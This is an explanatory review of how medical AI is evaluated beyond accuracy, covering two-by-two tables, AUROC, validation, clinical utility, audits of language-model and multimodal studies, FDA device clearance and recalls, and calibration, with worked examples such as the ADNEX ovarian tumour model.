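# Evaluating medical AI beyond accuracy: clinical utility, interpretability and fitness for deployment

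## How a medical AI system is scored

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from health data and uses them for diagnosis, prognosis or routine clinical work. Most published evaluations compare its outputs with a reference answer, such as a biopsy result or an exam answer key, and report how well the two agree. Measures of this agreement, such as accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and exam scores, are called "accuracy-type measures" here. They do not show whether doctors can trust the system's probabilities, whether using it improves decisions, whether anyone can check its reasoning, or whether it works in the clinic that will use it.

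Risk prediction models, one of the three kinds of system that make up most of the field, turn a patient's characteristics into a probability. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models for individual prognosis or diagnosis* separates diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is already present, from prognostic models, which estimate whether it will occur. British general practitioners use QRISK3, a prognostic model, to estimate a patient's risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years.

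Image-reading AI systems mark or score what looks abnormal in a scan, slide or photograph. Breast screening is a typical use. Two radiologists now read each British screening mammogram, and fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua, 2026). In November 2026, researchers led from Cambridge and Warwick launched a trial called EDITH to test whether AI can find suspicious areas that a radiologist might easily miss. The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (*England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, CNA, 2026).

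Large language models generate text in response to text. In electronic health records, they draft replies to patients' messages for clinicians to review (HIT Consultant, 2026). In a 2024 survey of 2,174 US hospitals, 31.5% reported using generative AI, which includes these models, within the health record (Becker's Hospital Review, *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*).

### The two-by-two table

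The system sorts patients into "disease" and "no disease", and a reference standard later shows who had the disease. Each patient then falls into one of four cells, depending on the system's label and the reference result. Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients have the disease, and the system flags 90% of the patients who have it and clears 90% of those who do not.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
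|---|---|---|---|
| Output "disease" | 180 true positives | 980 false positives | 1,160 |
| Output "no disease" | 20 false negatives | 8,820 true negatives | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The common measures are all fractions calculated from the counts in these cells. Accuracy is the share of all patients the system classifies correctly. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not.

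*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the results of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant in women awaiting surgery. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. When a predicted risk of 10% or more counted as high risk, ADNEX produced 414 true positives, 20 false negatives, 164 false positives and 296 true negatives.

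| Measure | Calculation | Invented example | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | True positives and true negatives ÷ all patients | 9,000 / 10,000 = 90% | 710 / 894 = 79% |
| Sensitivity | True positives ÷ patients with the disease | 180 / 200 = 90% | 414 / 434 = 95% |
| Specificity | True negatives ÷ patients without it | 8,820 / 9,800 = 90% | 296 / 460 = 64% |
| Positive predictive value | True positives ÷ flagged patients | 180 / 1,160 = 15.5% | 414 / 578 = 72% |
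| Negative predictive value | True negatives ÷ cleared patients | 8,820 / 8,840 = 99.8% | 296 / 316 = 94% |

The invented system's accuracy is eleven percentage points higher than ADNEX's, yet more than five in six of its alarms are false, while nearly three in four of ADNEX's are correct. The difference comes mostly from prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, which is 2% among the invented patients and 49% among ADNEX's. If half of the 10,000 invented patients were ill, the same system would give 4,500 true positives and 500 false positives, which would raise its positive predictive value to 90% without changing its accuracy.

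Prevalence also determines how accurate a useless system can be. Software that returned "no disease" for everyone would be right about 9,800 of the 10,000 patients, an accuracy of 98%, but would miss all 200 who are ill. The working system, at 90%, scores eight points lower. On the ADNEX data, giving everyone that same result would be only 51% accurate, so ADNEX's 79% is a real gain. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the rarer the condition, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by classifying everyone as low risk. In breast screening, where fewer than one mammogram in a hundred shows signs of cancer, calling every mammogram clear would be more than 99% accurate.

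Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem because sensitivity is calculated only among ill patients and specificity only among healthy ones. But both start from the true diagnosis, which nobody at the bedside knows yet. A doctor responding to an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which is the positive predictive value.

Accuracy also counts every error the same. With ADNEX, a false negative may lead to too limited an operation for a woman with cancer, and a false positive may lead to needlessly extensive surgery for a woman without it. The 10% threshold implies that doctors would accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Unlike accuracy, net benefit, a measure from decision analysis, includes that judgement in the score.

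The table suits language models less well. It works when a question has a fixed answer, as on a multiple-choice exam, where accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. But a drafted reply to a worried patient can be acceptable or wrong in many ways.

### The ROC curve

The counts for ADNEX depend on where doctors set the decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which they would act. If they lower it from 10% to 5%, sensitivity will probably rise and cannot fall, because the model will miss the same number of malignant tumours or fewer. Specificity will fall, because more women with benign tumours will count as high risk.

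The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold. Its vertical axis is sensitivity and its horizontal axis is the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity. The curve starts at a threshold so high that nobody counts as high risk. As the threshold drops past each patient, the curve moves up if that patient has the disease and right if they don't. If the model ranks patients well, the curve climbs steeply before it flattens.

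AUROC, the area under this curve, reduces it to one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ADNEX data contain 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs of one patient with the condition and one without, and the model's AUROC of 0.91 means that it gave the patient with the condition the higher score in about 91% of them. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review, equivalently describes AUROC as the average sensitivity over all false positive rates.

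A system that returns "no disease" for everyone has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, whatever its accuracy, because it gives all patients the same score. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is whether a predicted risk of 10% comes true in about 10% of such patients. It also does not change with prevalence if the scores keep the same distribution among patients with the disease and among those without it. A system with a high AUROC can therefore still produce mostly false alarms where the disease is rare. AUROC also ignores how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and for that reason Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUROC value is high enough to label a model useful.

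### Types of validation

All these figures depend on which patients the model is tested on. In internal validation, researchers test a model on the population that supplied its development data. They may hold some patients back, rotate which patients they hold back (cross-validation), or draw repeated random samples from the data (bootstrapping). This guards against overfitting, where a model has learned quirks of its development data that will not recur in new patients.

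External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place, period or setting. ADNEX's developers used data from 5,909 patients who entered their studies between 1999 and 2012. The 894 women in the table came later, between 2015 and 2019. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, distinguish internal validation, which assesses reproducibility, from external validation, which assesses whether performance carries over to other patients. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call external validation important but often neglected.

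A model that performs well in a second hospital may perform badly in a third, or in the same hospital some years later. The article *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* therefore argues that a model cannot be declared "externally valid" once and for all, and recommends assessing performance across many locations and over time.

Evaluations also differ in timing. In a retrospective evaluation, researchers run the system on stored records, while in a prospective one, the system produces its outputs as care happens. The radiology review *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* rates the two as equally important, because stored records offer large and varied test sets while prospective work shows how a model behaves in a real environment. Either kind can be internal or external. For example, a company that runs its mammogram reader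 on another hospital's ten-year-old archive has carried out an external validation, but it still doesn't know whether images would reach the software promptly on a busy day. Prospective evaluation doesn't always affect care either, since clinicians never see the outputs in a silent trial.

### From a correct output to a healthier patient

A patient normally benefits from a system's output only if the output is right, it arrives in time, someone acts on it, and the action helps. Much of the evidence on how this sequence succeeds or fails comes from older diagnostic tests. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) drew on randomised trials that assigned patients to one test or another and followed them through treatment.

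In one of those trials, doctors used fluorescence cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder under special light, to look for early cancer. They found and treated substantially more lesions than with white light alone, and the cancer recurred less often. In another trial, faster results helped patients who had contracted pneumonia on a ventilator. A rapid test showed which antibiotics would work an average of 2.8 days sooner than the standard test, and the patients spent fewer days with fever and on the ventilator.

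Two diagnostic tests failed to change treatment because doctors did not trust the results enough to act on them. PCR, which detects genetic material from microbes, was expected to distinguish viral from bacterial chest infections more quickly. Physicians were unwilling to treat on PCR alone and waited for the slower bacterial results, so treatment began no earlier. In lung cancer, PET scans correctly identified patients whose disease had spread too far for surgery to help, but surgeons still preferred to confirm the finding by operating, so the scans did not reduce the number of patients who had their chests opened.

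The last step can also fail. *Defining the clinical pathway in Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test with 99% accuracy for a condition that has no effective treatment.

The invented example shows how the benefit can shrink. If three quarters of the 180 correct alarms arrive in time, clinicians act on two thirds of those, and treatment helps half of the patients who get it, then 135 patients have a timely alarm, 90 are treated and 45 benefit. Clinicians cannot tell true alarms from false ones in advance, so the same timing and response rates apply to the 980 false alarms, and 490 people without the disease receive an intervention they did not need. None of this changes the system's accuracy or sensitivity, which are both 90%.

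Accuracy measures show only whether a system's output is right, so other effects need other study designs. In 1991, Fryback and Thornbury proposed a scale that sorts medical imaging studies by what they assess. Its six levels are, in order, technical quality, diagnostic accuracy, effects on the doctor's thinking, effects on treatment, patient outcomes, and value for society. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology* applies an adapted version to commercial AI products and places stand-alone sensitivity, specificity and AUROC at level two.

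Fryback and Thornbury considered each level necessary but not sufficient. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues add that a new test does not always have to be more accurate than the old one. It can help by being equally accurate but faster or less harmful. This is part of the case for EDITH. If AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice, some mammograms may need only one radiologist, which would free the other for diagnosis and treatment.

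### Why accuracy-type measures became the default

Medical AI systems are often scored on accuracy, largely because it is inexpensive to measure. Hospitals already hold large archives of scans and records with the diagnosis attached, and a developer can test a system on them without recruiting patients or clinicians. The result is one number, which journals, buyers and competing developers can easily use to rank systems.

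Trials that measure patient outcomes are far more demanding than accuracy tests on stored records. If we generously assume that all 200 patients with the disease in the invented example would come to harm without the system and that it spares 45 of them, the rate of harm falls from 2% to 1.55%, ignoring any harm from false alarms. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each arm, and researchers must follow all of them until the harm has had time to occur. Estimating sensitivity and specificity to within about four percentage points takes only 200 stored records of patients with the disease and 200 of patients without it. But because half the patients in such an archive are ill, a predictive value calculated from it would be 90%, compared with 15.5% in the clinic.

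Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues note that trials of tests often need samples several orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments. A conference abstract by Mallett and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*, lists other obstacles: high costs, ethical objections to randomising patients to tests, and follow-up so long that the test or the treatment changes before the results are in. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, found that researchers rarely run such trials and commonly settle for cohort studies.

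Imaging researchers generally use accuracy as a stand-in for patient outcomes because they assume that the treatment that follows will work. According to *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, this assumption is often invalid. Regulation has done little to weaken it. *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of tests for infectious disease, reports that the studies manufacturers submit to the US Food and Drug Administration before launch concentrate on technical performance and diagnostic accuracy. These data may not satisfy the insurers who later decide whether to pay for the test.

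## What audits of studies and cleared devices have found

Several research teams have read hundreds or thousands of evaluations of medical AI and recorded the properties assessed in each. Others have reviewed the documents that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes about the AI devices it allows onto the market. The teams used different counting rules and looked at different kinds of system, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But nearly all found that accuracy-type measures were common, checks of calibration and clinical utility were much less common, and prospective evaluation was rare.

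### Language models

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Accuracy was the primary measure in 95.4% of them, though this category covers any agreement with a reference answer, not just the strict share of correct answers. Researchers looked at fairness, bias or toxicity in 15.8% of the studies, deployment considerations in 4.6%, and calibration or uncertainty in 1.2%, or about six studies.

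Only 5% of the studies used data from the care of real patients. The most common task, in 44.5% of studies, was to show medical knowledge, for example by answering licensing exam questions. Only one study had a model assign billing codes, and only one had a model write prescriptions.

One reason so few chatbot studies measure calibration may be that a chatbot, unlike a risk model, normally answers without giving a probability, so researchers have to ask for a confidence level or extract it in some other way. The only similar explanation for the shortage of real patient data is that exam questions are free and carry no privacy risk.

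These figures are best read as a baseline, since they cover roughly the first fifteen months after ChatGPT's release, when many researchers were trying out a new tool on whatever questions were available. Later reviewers have found more work with real patients but little change in what researchers measure.

In the closest repeat, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same categories to 187 eye-medicine studies found in a November 2024 search. Of these, 94.1% assessed accuracy and 2.7% assessed calibration or uncertainty. Just under a quarter (24.1%) used real patient data, and another 25.7% gave too little detail to tell where their data came from. Only four studies tested a model in a working eye clinic.

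Zhang and colleagues also tried to pool the results on diagnosis, the task with the most uniform methods. Across 28 evaluations, the models named the right diagnosis 59% of the time, but chance explained almost none of the variation between the results. GPT-3.5 even scored higher than its successor, GPT-4. The most likely explanation is that different teams used cases of different difficulty. If so, even accuracy, which almost every study measures, can't be compared between studies.

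*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count so far. It used language models to help sort the studies and identified 4,609 peer-reviewed ones published up to September 2025.

| Type of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real-world patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
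| of which prospective randomised trials | 19 | 0.4% |

The rise from 5% to 23% in the share of studies using real patient data probably overstates the change, because the two teams sorted studies by different rules. At least a quarter of the 4,609 studies had sample sizes below 30. A model that answers 24 of 30 cases correctly scores 80%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

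Reviews of narrower areas have found similar practices. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* covers 31 studies, 21 of which relied on synthetic or curated cases. In most of the 31, researchers asked the model each question only once, so they could not tell whether it would repeat its answer. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, a review of models adapted for clinical use, describes the reporting of calibration, fairness and safety outcomes as inconsistent.

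In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) sorted 247 studies from a January 2025 search into the categories of a Japanese government guideline on AI for business. Of these studies, 57.9% assessed accuracy and 37.7% assessed "fairness and inclusiveness". Two assessed privacy protection and none assessed security.

Matsuoka and colleagues assigned studies to categories by keyword, and their keywords for fairness include "concise", "comprehensive" and "acceptability" as well as "bias". A study that asked doctors whether a chatbot's answers were concise could therefore count as a study of fairness. This means the results don't show that attention to fairness has more than doubled since the baseline review, and the low average score in this category (0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1) is weak evidence for their suggestion that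 models struggle to produce equitable answers.

A language model, GPT-5 mini, helped with the sorting, and no independent human reader checked the result. Matsuoka and colleagues instead ran an automated test, in which 98.9% of the extracted values were in the category implied by their metric type. This shows that the sorting was consistent, but a consistent rule can still misclassify metrics, for example by putting conciseness under fairness.

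Privacy and security are both nearly absent from the studies, and these two findings depend least on the choice of keywords. Matsuoka and colleagues caution that these are gaps in reporting, not evidence that the models perform badly. The same caution applies to every count of this kind. A model that nobody has tested for calibration may be well calibrated, or it may resemble the Epic sepsis model, a widely used hospital warning system that missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it.

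### Models that combine several kinds of data

Models that predict risk or read medical images have been studied for longer than language models, and more of their developers check calibration. The most detailed recent audit covers multimodal models, which combine at least two separately acquired sources of data, such as a scan and blood tests. To use one, a clinic has to order the additional test and get the result back before the decision.

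*Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) examined 177 studies that compared a multimodal model with a simpler one. Of these, 81 came from an earlier systematic review whose search ended in January 2025. The other 96 came from a random sample of newer PubMed records, up to September 2026. Feng weighted the newer studies to represent all 926 records from the PubMed search, so the percentages for the recent period are estimates.

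| What the researchers reported | Earlier studies | Recent studies (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for every data source | 69.1% | 46.0% |
| Statistical uncertainty of the gain in performance | 46.9% | 41.2% |
| The gain confirmed by external validation | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| Calibration | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| Decision utility | 9.9% | 24.1% |
| Performance with one data source missing | 3.7% | 7.2% |
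| Cost or burden of acquiring the extra data | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Prospective evaluation | 0% | 0% |
| A claim of clinical usefulness or better care | 84.0% | 87.7% |

"Decision utility" here means an analysis of whether acting on the model at some decision threshold would do more good than harm. The usual method was decision curve analysis, which compares the model's net benefit with that of treating everyone and of treating no one. Chance would not easily explain the rise from 9.9% to 24.1%, but the true increase could be anywhere from 3 to 26 percentage points. The apparent improvement in calibration could be due to chance.

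In sixteen of the studies, researchers recruited patients prospectively but ran the model on their data afterwards, which Feng did not count as prospective evaluation. That design controls which patients enter the study and how staff record their data, but it does not show whether the scan and blood results would have reached the model before the doctor had to decide. Feng read a sample of the recent literature, so a few prospective evaluations may exist outside it, though the statistical upper limit on their share is about 4% in either period.

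The table also counts analyses regardless of their results. A calibration plot counted even if it showed that the model's probabilities were badly wrong, and a decision curve counted even if the researchers had drawn it with the same hospital's data that they had used to build the model. An estimated 22% of all the studies assessed decision utility, but only 4.3% also assessed calibration and validated the model externally.

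Thirteen studies had titles that named a nomogram (a printed scoring chart) or a radiomics model (which works from measurements that software takes from scans). Nine of these thirteen (69%) included decision curves, compared with 15% of the other studies. Decision curves seem to be a standard figure in these kinds of studies, so some authors may include them more from convention than from interest in decisions.

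Feng did most of the coding alone. A second reviewer recoded 36 of the studies without seeing the original answers and agreed on 89% to 100% of them, depending on the item. That is good agreement for this kind of judgement.

### How a missing comparator inflates the gain

Researchers usually justify a multimodal model by its gain in AUROC over a single-source model. The size of that gain depends on which single-source model they compare it with, and they sometimes leave out the best one.

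Suppose a team wants to use patients' clinical history, CT scans and blood tests to predict whose cancer will return. A model using all three sources reaches an AUROC of 0.85. History alone would give 0.80, the scan alone 0.74 and the blood tests alone 0.70, so the combined model improves on the best single source by 0.05. But if the team never fits a model on history alone, it can only compare the combined model with the scan or the blood tests, and the reported gain over the best of these is 0.11. The reported gain grows by 0.06, the difference between the history and scan models, even though the combined model and the patients are the same.

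Feng measured this distance in 78 studies that included a separate model for each source. The average reported gain was 0.046, but it would have been 0.108 without the model for the strongest source.

That is the worst case, because it assumes that researchers always omit the strongest source. If they instead fit only one single-source model, chosen at random, the average gain would rise to about 0.081, almost the same as the 0.080 average in the less complete studies. This match does not prove that missing comparators caused the difference between the two groups, since the groups may also differ in their patients or methods. After adjustment for test size, period and external validation, fully compared studies still reported gains that were 0.030 smaller (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.056).

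The model that studies leave out is often the cheapest one. Sixty of the 78 studies had a model built on structured clinical data, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory values. In 27 of the 60, that model was the best single-source model or tied for best. A hospital could therefore pay for a scan or a genetic test because of a gain that mostly disappears when compared with a model that uses data already in the patient's record.

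A weak comparator can have the same effect as a missing one. The largest gain in the audit, 0.532, came from a study of 18 patients in which the image-only model had an AUROC of 0.26, which is worse than guessing, so almost any model would have looked much better. Studies whose comparator scored 0.70 or lower reported a median gain of 0.127, compared with 0.023 for those whose comparator scored above 0.90. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a comparator that scores 0.90 leaves at most 0.10 to gain.

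Feng's standard is arguably too strict for one common design. If a clinic already records every patient's history and wants to know whether to add a CT scan, the right comparison is between history alone and history plus the scan. Feng's standard counts a study that makes this comparison as incomplete unless it also includes a scan-only model, which isn't needed to answer the clinic's question. Some of the 54% of recent studies that fell short may have made the comparison their readers needed.

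### Claims and evidence

Feng also recorded the strongest claim about clinical value in each paper's abstract or conclusion. Only 16.0% of the earlier papers and an estimated 12.3% of the recent ones discussed only how well the model predicted. Most of the others said the model was potentially useful in the clinic. Another 3.7% of the earlier papers and an estimated 13.7% of the recent ones said it would improve care or patients' outcomes.

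The studies with the least evidence, those with neither an analysis of decision utility nor a prospective evaluation, claimed usefulness or better care at nearly the same rate as all studies. Among these studies, 83.6% of the earlier group and an estimated 85.9% of the recent group made such claims.

The figure for claims of any kind includes some very mild ones. A statement that a model "may support" decisions counted as a claim of potential usefulness, but few medical papers would omit such a statement, and it is almost impossible to disprove. The coding here was also less certain, with the two reviewers agreeing on 86% of the claims.

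The firmer claims, that care would improve, are more worrying. They were more common in studies that added a decision curve to the usual analysis (an estimated 32%, compared with 6.5% of the rest). A decision curve uses stored data to estimate what would happen if clinicians acted on the model at a given threshold. Only a prospective study can show whether clinicians would act on the model and whether their patients would then do better. None of these studies was prospective, so the claims went beyond the evidence.

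It is less clear that such claims are becoming more common. When Feng added studies from a second database, Embase, the increase from 3.7% was no longer statistically significant.

### Neurosurgery

*Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) examines how far models in one specialty progress after publication. It reviews 1,063 studies from 2015 to 2026, with models that predict such things as the genetic type of a brain tumour, the rupture of an aneurysm or recovery after spinal surgery. The review ranks each study by the furthest stage it had reached.

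| Furthest stage reached | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Development only | 679 | 63.9% |
| Validation at another site or in a later period | 332 | 31.2% |
| A usable tool, such as a web calculator | 34 | 3.2% |
| Prospective clinical evaluation | 15 | 1.4% |
| Study of impact or implementation | 0 | 0% |
| Regulatory clearance or routine use | 3 | 0.3% |

Only two of the 1,063 studies were designed solely to test an existing model. In all the others where the design was clear, the researchers developed their own model. A surgeon who wants to know whether a published model works elsewhere will therefore usually find another new model instead of an independent test.

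Ghimire and colleagues found some assessment of calibration in 36.2% of the studies and decision curves in 17.9%. The calibration share is higher than among multimodal models, perhaps because so much of this work uses conventional statistics. Logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, appeared in 40% of the studies.

Discrimination looked good, with a pooled AUROC of 0.86 across the 451 studies that reported one. The pooled value was the same among externally or temporally validated studies and among studies not rated at high risk of bias, which is some reassurance that the weakest research isn't responsible for the high average.

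However, the average doesn't help much in judging a particular model. Ghimire and colleagues estimate that the AUROC in a new setting would usually fall between 0.68 and 0.94. The pooled studies also cover very different tasks. Models that identify a tumour's mutation from a scan averaged 0.91, while models that predict whether epilepsy surgery will stop a patient's seizures averaged 0.73.

Poor results may also be missing from the literature. Very few of the studies reported an AUROC below 0.70, and the results follow the pattern one would expect if researchers tended not to publish poor ones. Ghimire and colleagues note that the pattern could have other causes, including the mathematical link between an AUROC and its margin of error. If selective publication is the cause, no review of published papers can correct for it.

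About 90% of the studies had a high risk of bias, and none had a low risk, under PROBAST, a checklist for flaws in prediction studies. These ratings overlap with the other findings, since missing calibration and missing external validation were two of the main reasons for a poor score, so they should not count as separate evidence against the same studies.

### Devices on the US market

US regulators may demand more than journals do before a product reaches patients, depending on its route to market. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe three routes in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. Premarket approval is the strictest and is typically for devices that could cause serious injury or illness. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The 510(k) route is for devices that resemble something already on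 sale, and it accounted for 668 of the 691 AI devices in their study.

Under 510(k), a manufacturer names an existing device, the predicate, and shows that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to it. If the FDA agrees, it clears the product for sale. The evidence may include performance tests, but the manufacturer does not have to run a prospective clinical trial or show that patients benefit. The new device can then serve as the predicate for the next one. If the first device in a chain was never thoroughly tested, later ones may not have been either. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace back to predicates that contained no AI.

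There is a reasonable case for such a route, because a small change to a familiar product rarely needs a new trial, and requiring one could delay improvements for patients by years. The case is weaker for software that learns from data, because two programs can have the same purpose and still make different mistakes on different patients.

Lin and colleagues read the FDA's public decision summaries for the 691 AI devices it cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Nearly half (46.7%) did not state the design of the study behind the decision. Six cited a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes.

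Even measures of accuracy were usually missing from the FDA's summaries. Sensitivity appeared in 24.0% of the summaries, specificity in 22.0%, and AUROC and positive predictive value in 6.2% each. A hospital could seldom find out from a summary how many of a device's alarms would be false. Only 4.5% of the summaries described the demographics of the patients in the tests.

These numbers look worse than they are for two reasons. First, the FDA's list of AI devices includes whole PET/CT scanners. Their AI sharpens images or speeds up imaging, and a doctor makes the diagnosis, so sensitivity to a disease may not be the relevant measure. Second, evidence can exist outside the summary. Lin and colleagues found at least one related peer-reviewed publication for 39.4% of the devices.

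In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered clinical trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They could link 34 of the devices, or 2.5%, to a trial. Twelve had posted results in the trial registry, and twelve had led to a peer-reviewed article.

Only three of the 34 trials had a patient outcome as the main endpoint, so most were not designed to show a benefit to patients. The main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health in 28 trials, and a process measure such as efficiency in the other three. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and 25 enrolled about 500 people or fewer. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 as prospective, but their breakdown lists four as retrospective.

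The title of their paper claims more than their search can support. They found the trials through registry links in the FDA's summaries of 510(k) decisions, and they could not open all of these in full. A trial that began after clearance would normally be missing from a summary written at the time of clearance. They also did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Because they classified each trial only by its main endpoint, a trial that recorded deaths as a secondary result would not count.

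The earlier device audit by Lin and colleagues found publications for 272 devices on a list half as long, because it accepted any paper that analysed a device's performance. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted only papers from registered trials and found twelve. The figure of three is therefore best read as the number of outcome trials traceable from the FDA's public records. The real number is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher for outcome trials to be common among 1,357 devices.

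The figures also do not show that AI devices are worse than others, because Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of ordinary devices. Many ordinary devices also reach the market through 510(k) without a trial.

### Recalls

If limited evidence lets faulty products through, devices without clinical validation should have more problems after they go on sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* by matching 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with a total of 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these.

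Lee and colleagues then sorted the devices by whether the FDA's summary mentioned a prospective trial, a test on retrospective data or no clinical validation. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with the others (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This estimate adjusts for the device's medical specialty, when it was cleared and whether its manufacturer was publicly traded. Having a publicly traded manufacturer was more strongly associated with recalls, with an odds ratio of 5.9.

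The result is an association, and it could plausibly arise for reasons that have little to do with validation. Large public companies make scanners and other complex machines that now contain some AI. These machines are more likely to be recalled because they have many parts that can fail, and more likely to lack validation because their manufacturers may have had no reason to run a clinical study of the AI component. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device was a machine or software, or for how many hospitals used it.

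The recalls that Lin and colleagues list give this explanation some support. The reasons for them include a weak battery, a faulty locking mechanism that prevented scanning, and lubricating grease that left marks on images of the head. Testing an algorithm on stored scans would not have caught any of these faults. Software problems caused most of the listed recalls, but many were ordinary bugs, such as a program that started slowly or brought up the wrong patient when a doctor compared scans.

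The timing of recalls is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recall events came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. But a device that has been on sale for only a year can't have had a later recall, so in a group with many new products, early recalls will make up a large share of the total even if the products are no less reliable than older ones.

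Some of the recalls involved faults that a clinical study before clearance could have revealed. For example, one device on Lin and colleagues' list had such low sensitivity that it delayed patients' diagnosis and treatment.

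## Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a risk model assigns higher risks to patients who have the condition than to patients who don't, and calibration is how closely its predicted risks match the observed rates of the condition. A model can do well on one and poorly on the other, but researchers report discrimination far more often than calibration.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the difference between discrimination and calibration with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. Suppose someone divided all of its predicted risks by 100. A predicted cancer risk of 95% would become 0.95%, and one of 20% would become 0.2%. Every pair of women would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would stay at 0.911. But no predicted risk could exceed 1%, so no woman would reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery, even if she almost certainly had cancer.

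A model can also be well calibrated but unable to distinguish patients who have a disease from those who don't. A model that gave each of the 894 women in the ADNEX data a risk of 49% would be well calibrated, because 49% of them had cancer. Its AUROC would be 0.5, and it would be no help in deciding which operation each woman needed.

Less extreme cases occur in practice. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. The NICE Framingham model had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, a health service would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2 and 206 using NICE Framingham. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would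 therefore almost double the number of men selected for treatment.

### Four levels of calibration

Statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equals the share of patients who have the condition. Weak calibration also requires that predicted risks are, on average, neither too extreme (too close to 0% or 100%) nor too moderate (too close to the prevalence).

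Moderate calibration requires the predicted risk to match the proportion of patients who have the condition, at every level of risk. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have the condition. Strong calibration requires the same match for every combination of the patient characteristics that the model uses, which is unachievable in practice.

The difference between moderate and strong calibration can matter to patients. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of cancer for each of 100 premenopausal and 100 postmenopausal women, and cancer is found in 4 of the younger women and 16 of the older ones. Overall, 20 of the 200 women have cancer, exactly as predicted, but the predicted risk was too high for the younger women and too low for the older ones. Researchers can look for such errors by checking calibration separately in important subgroups, as Van Calster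 and colleagues did for ADNEX by menopausal status.

### What each measure can hide

The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) tests mean calibration:

O:E = number of patients with the condition ÷ sum of all predicted risks

A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk on average, and a ratio below 1 means it overestimates. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a model that is badly wrong for most patients can still have a ratio of 1.

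The calibration slope tests the spread. Researchers fit this equation to the validation data, where b is the slope:

log odds of having the condition = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk

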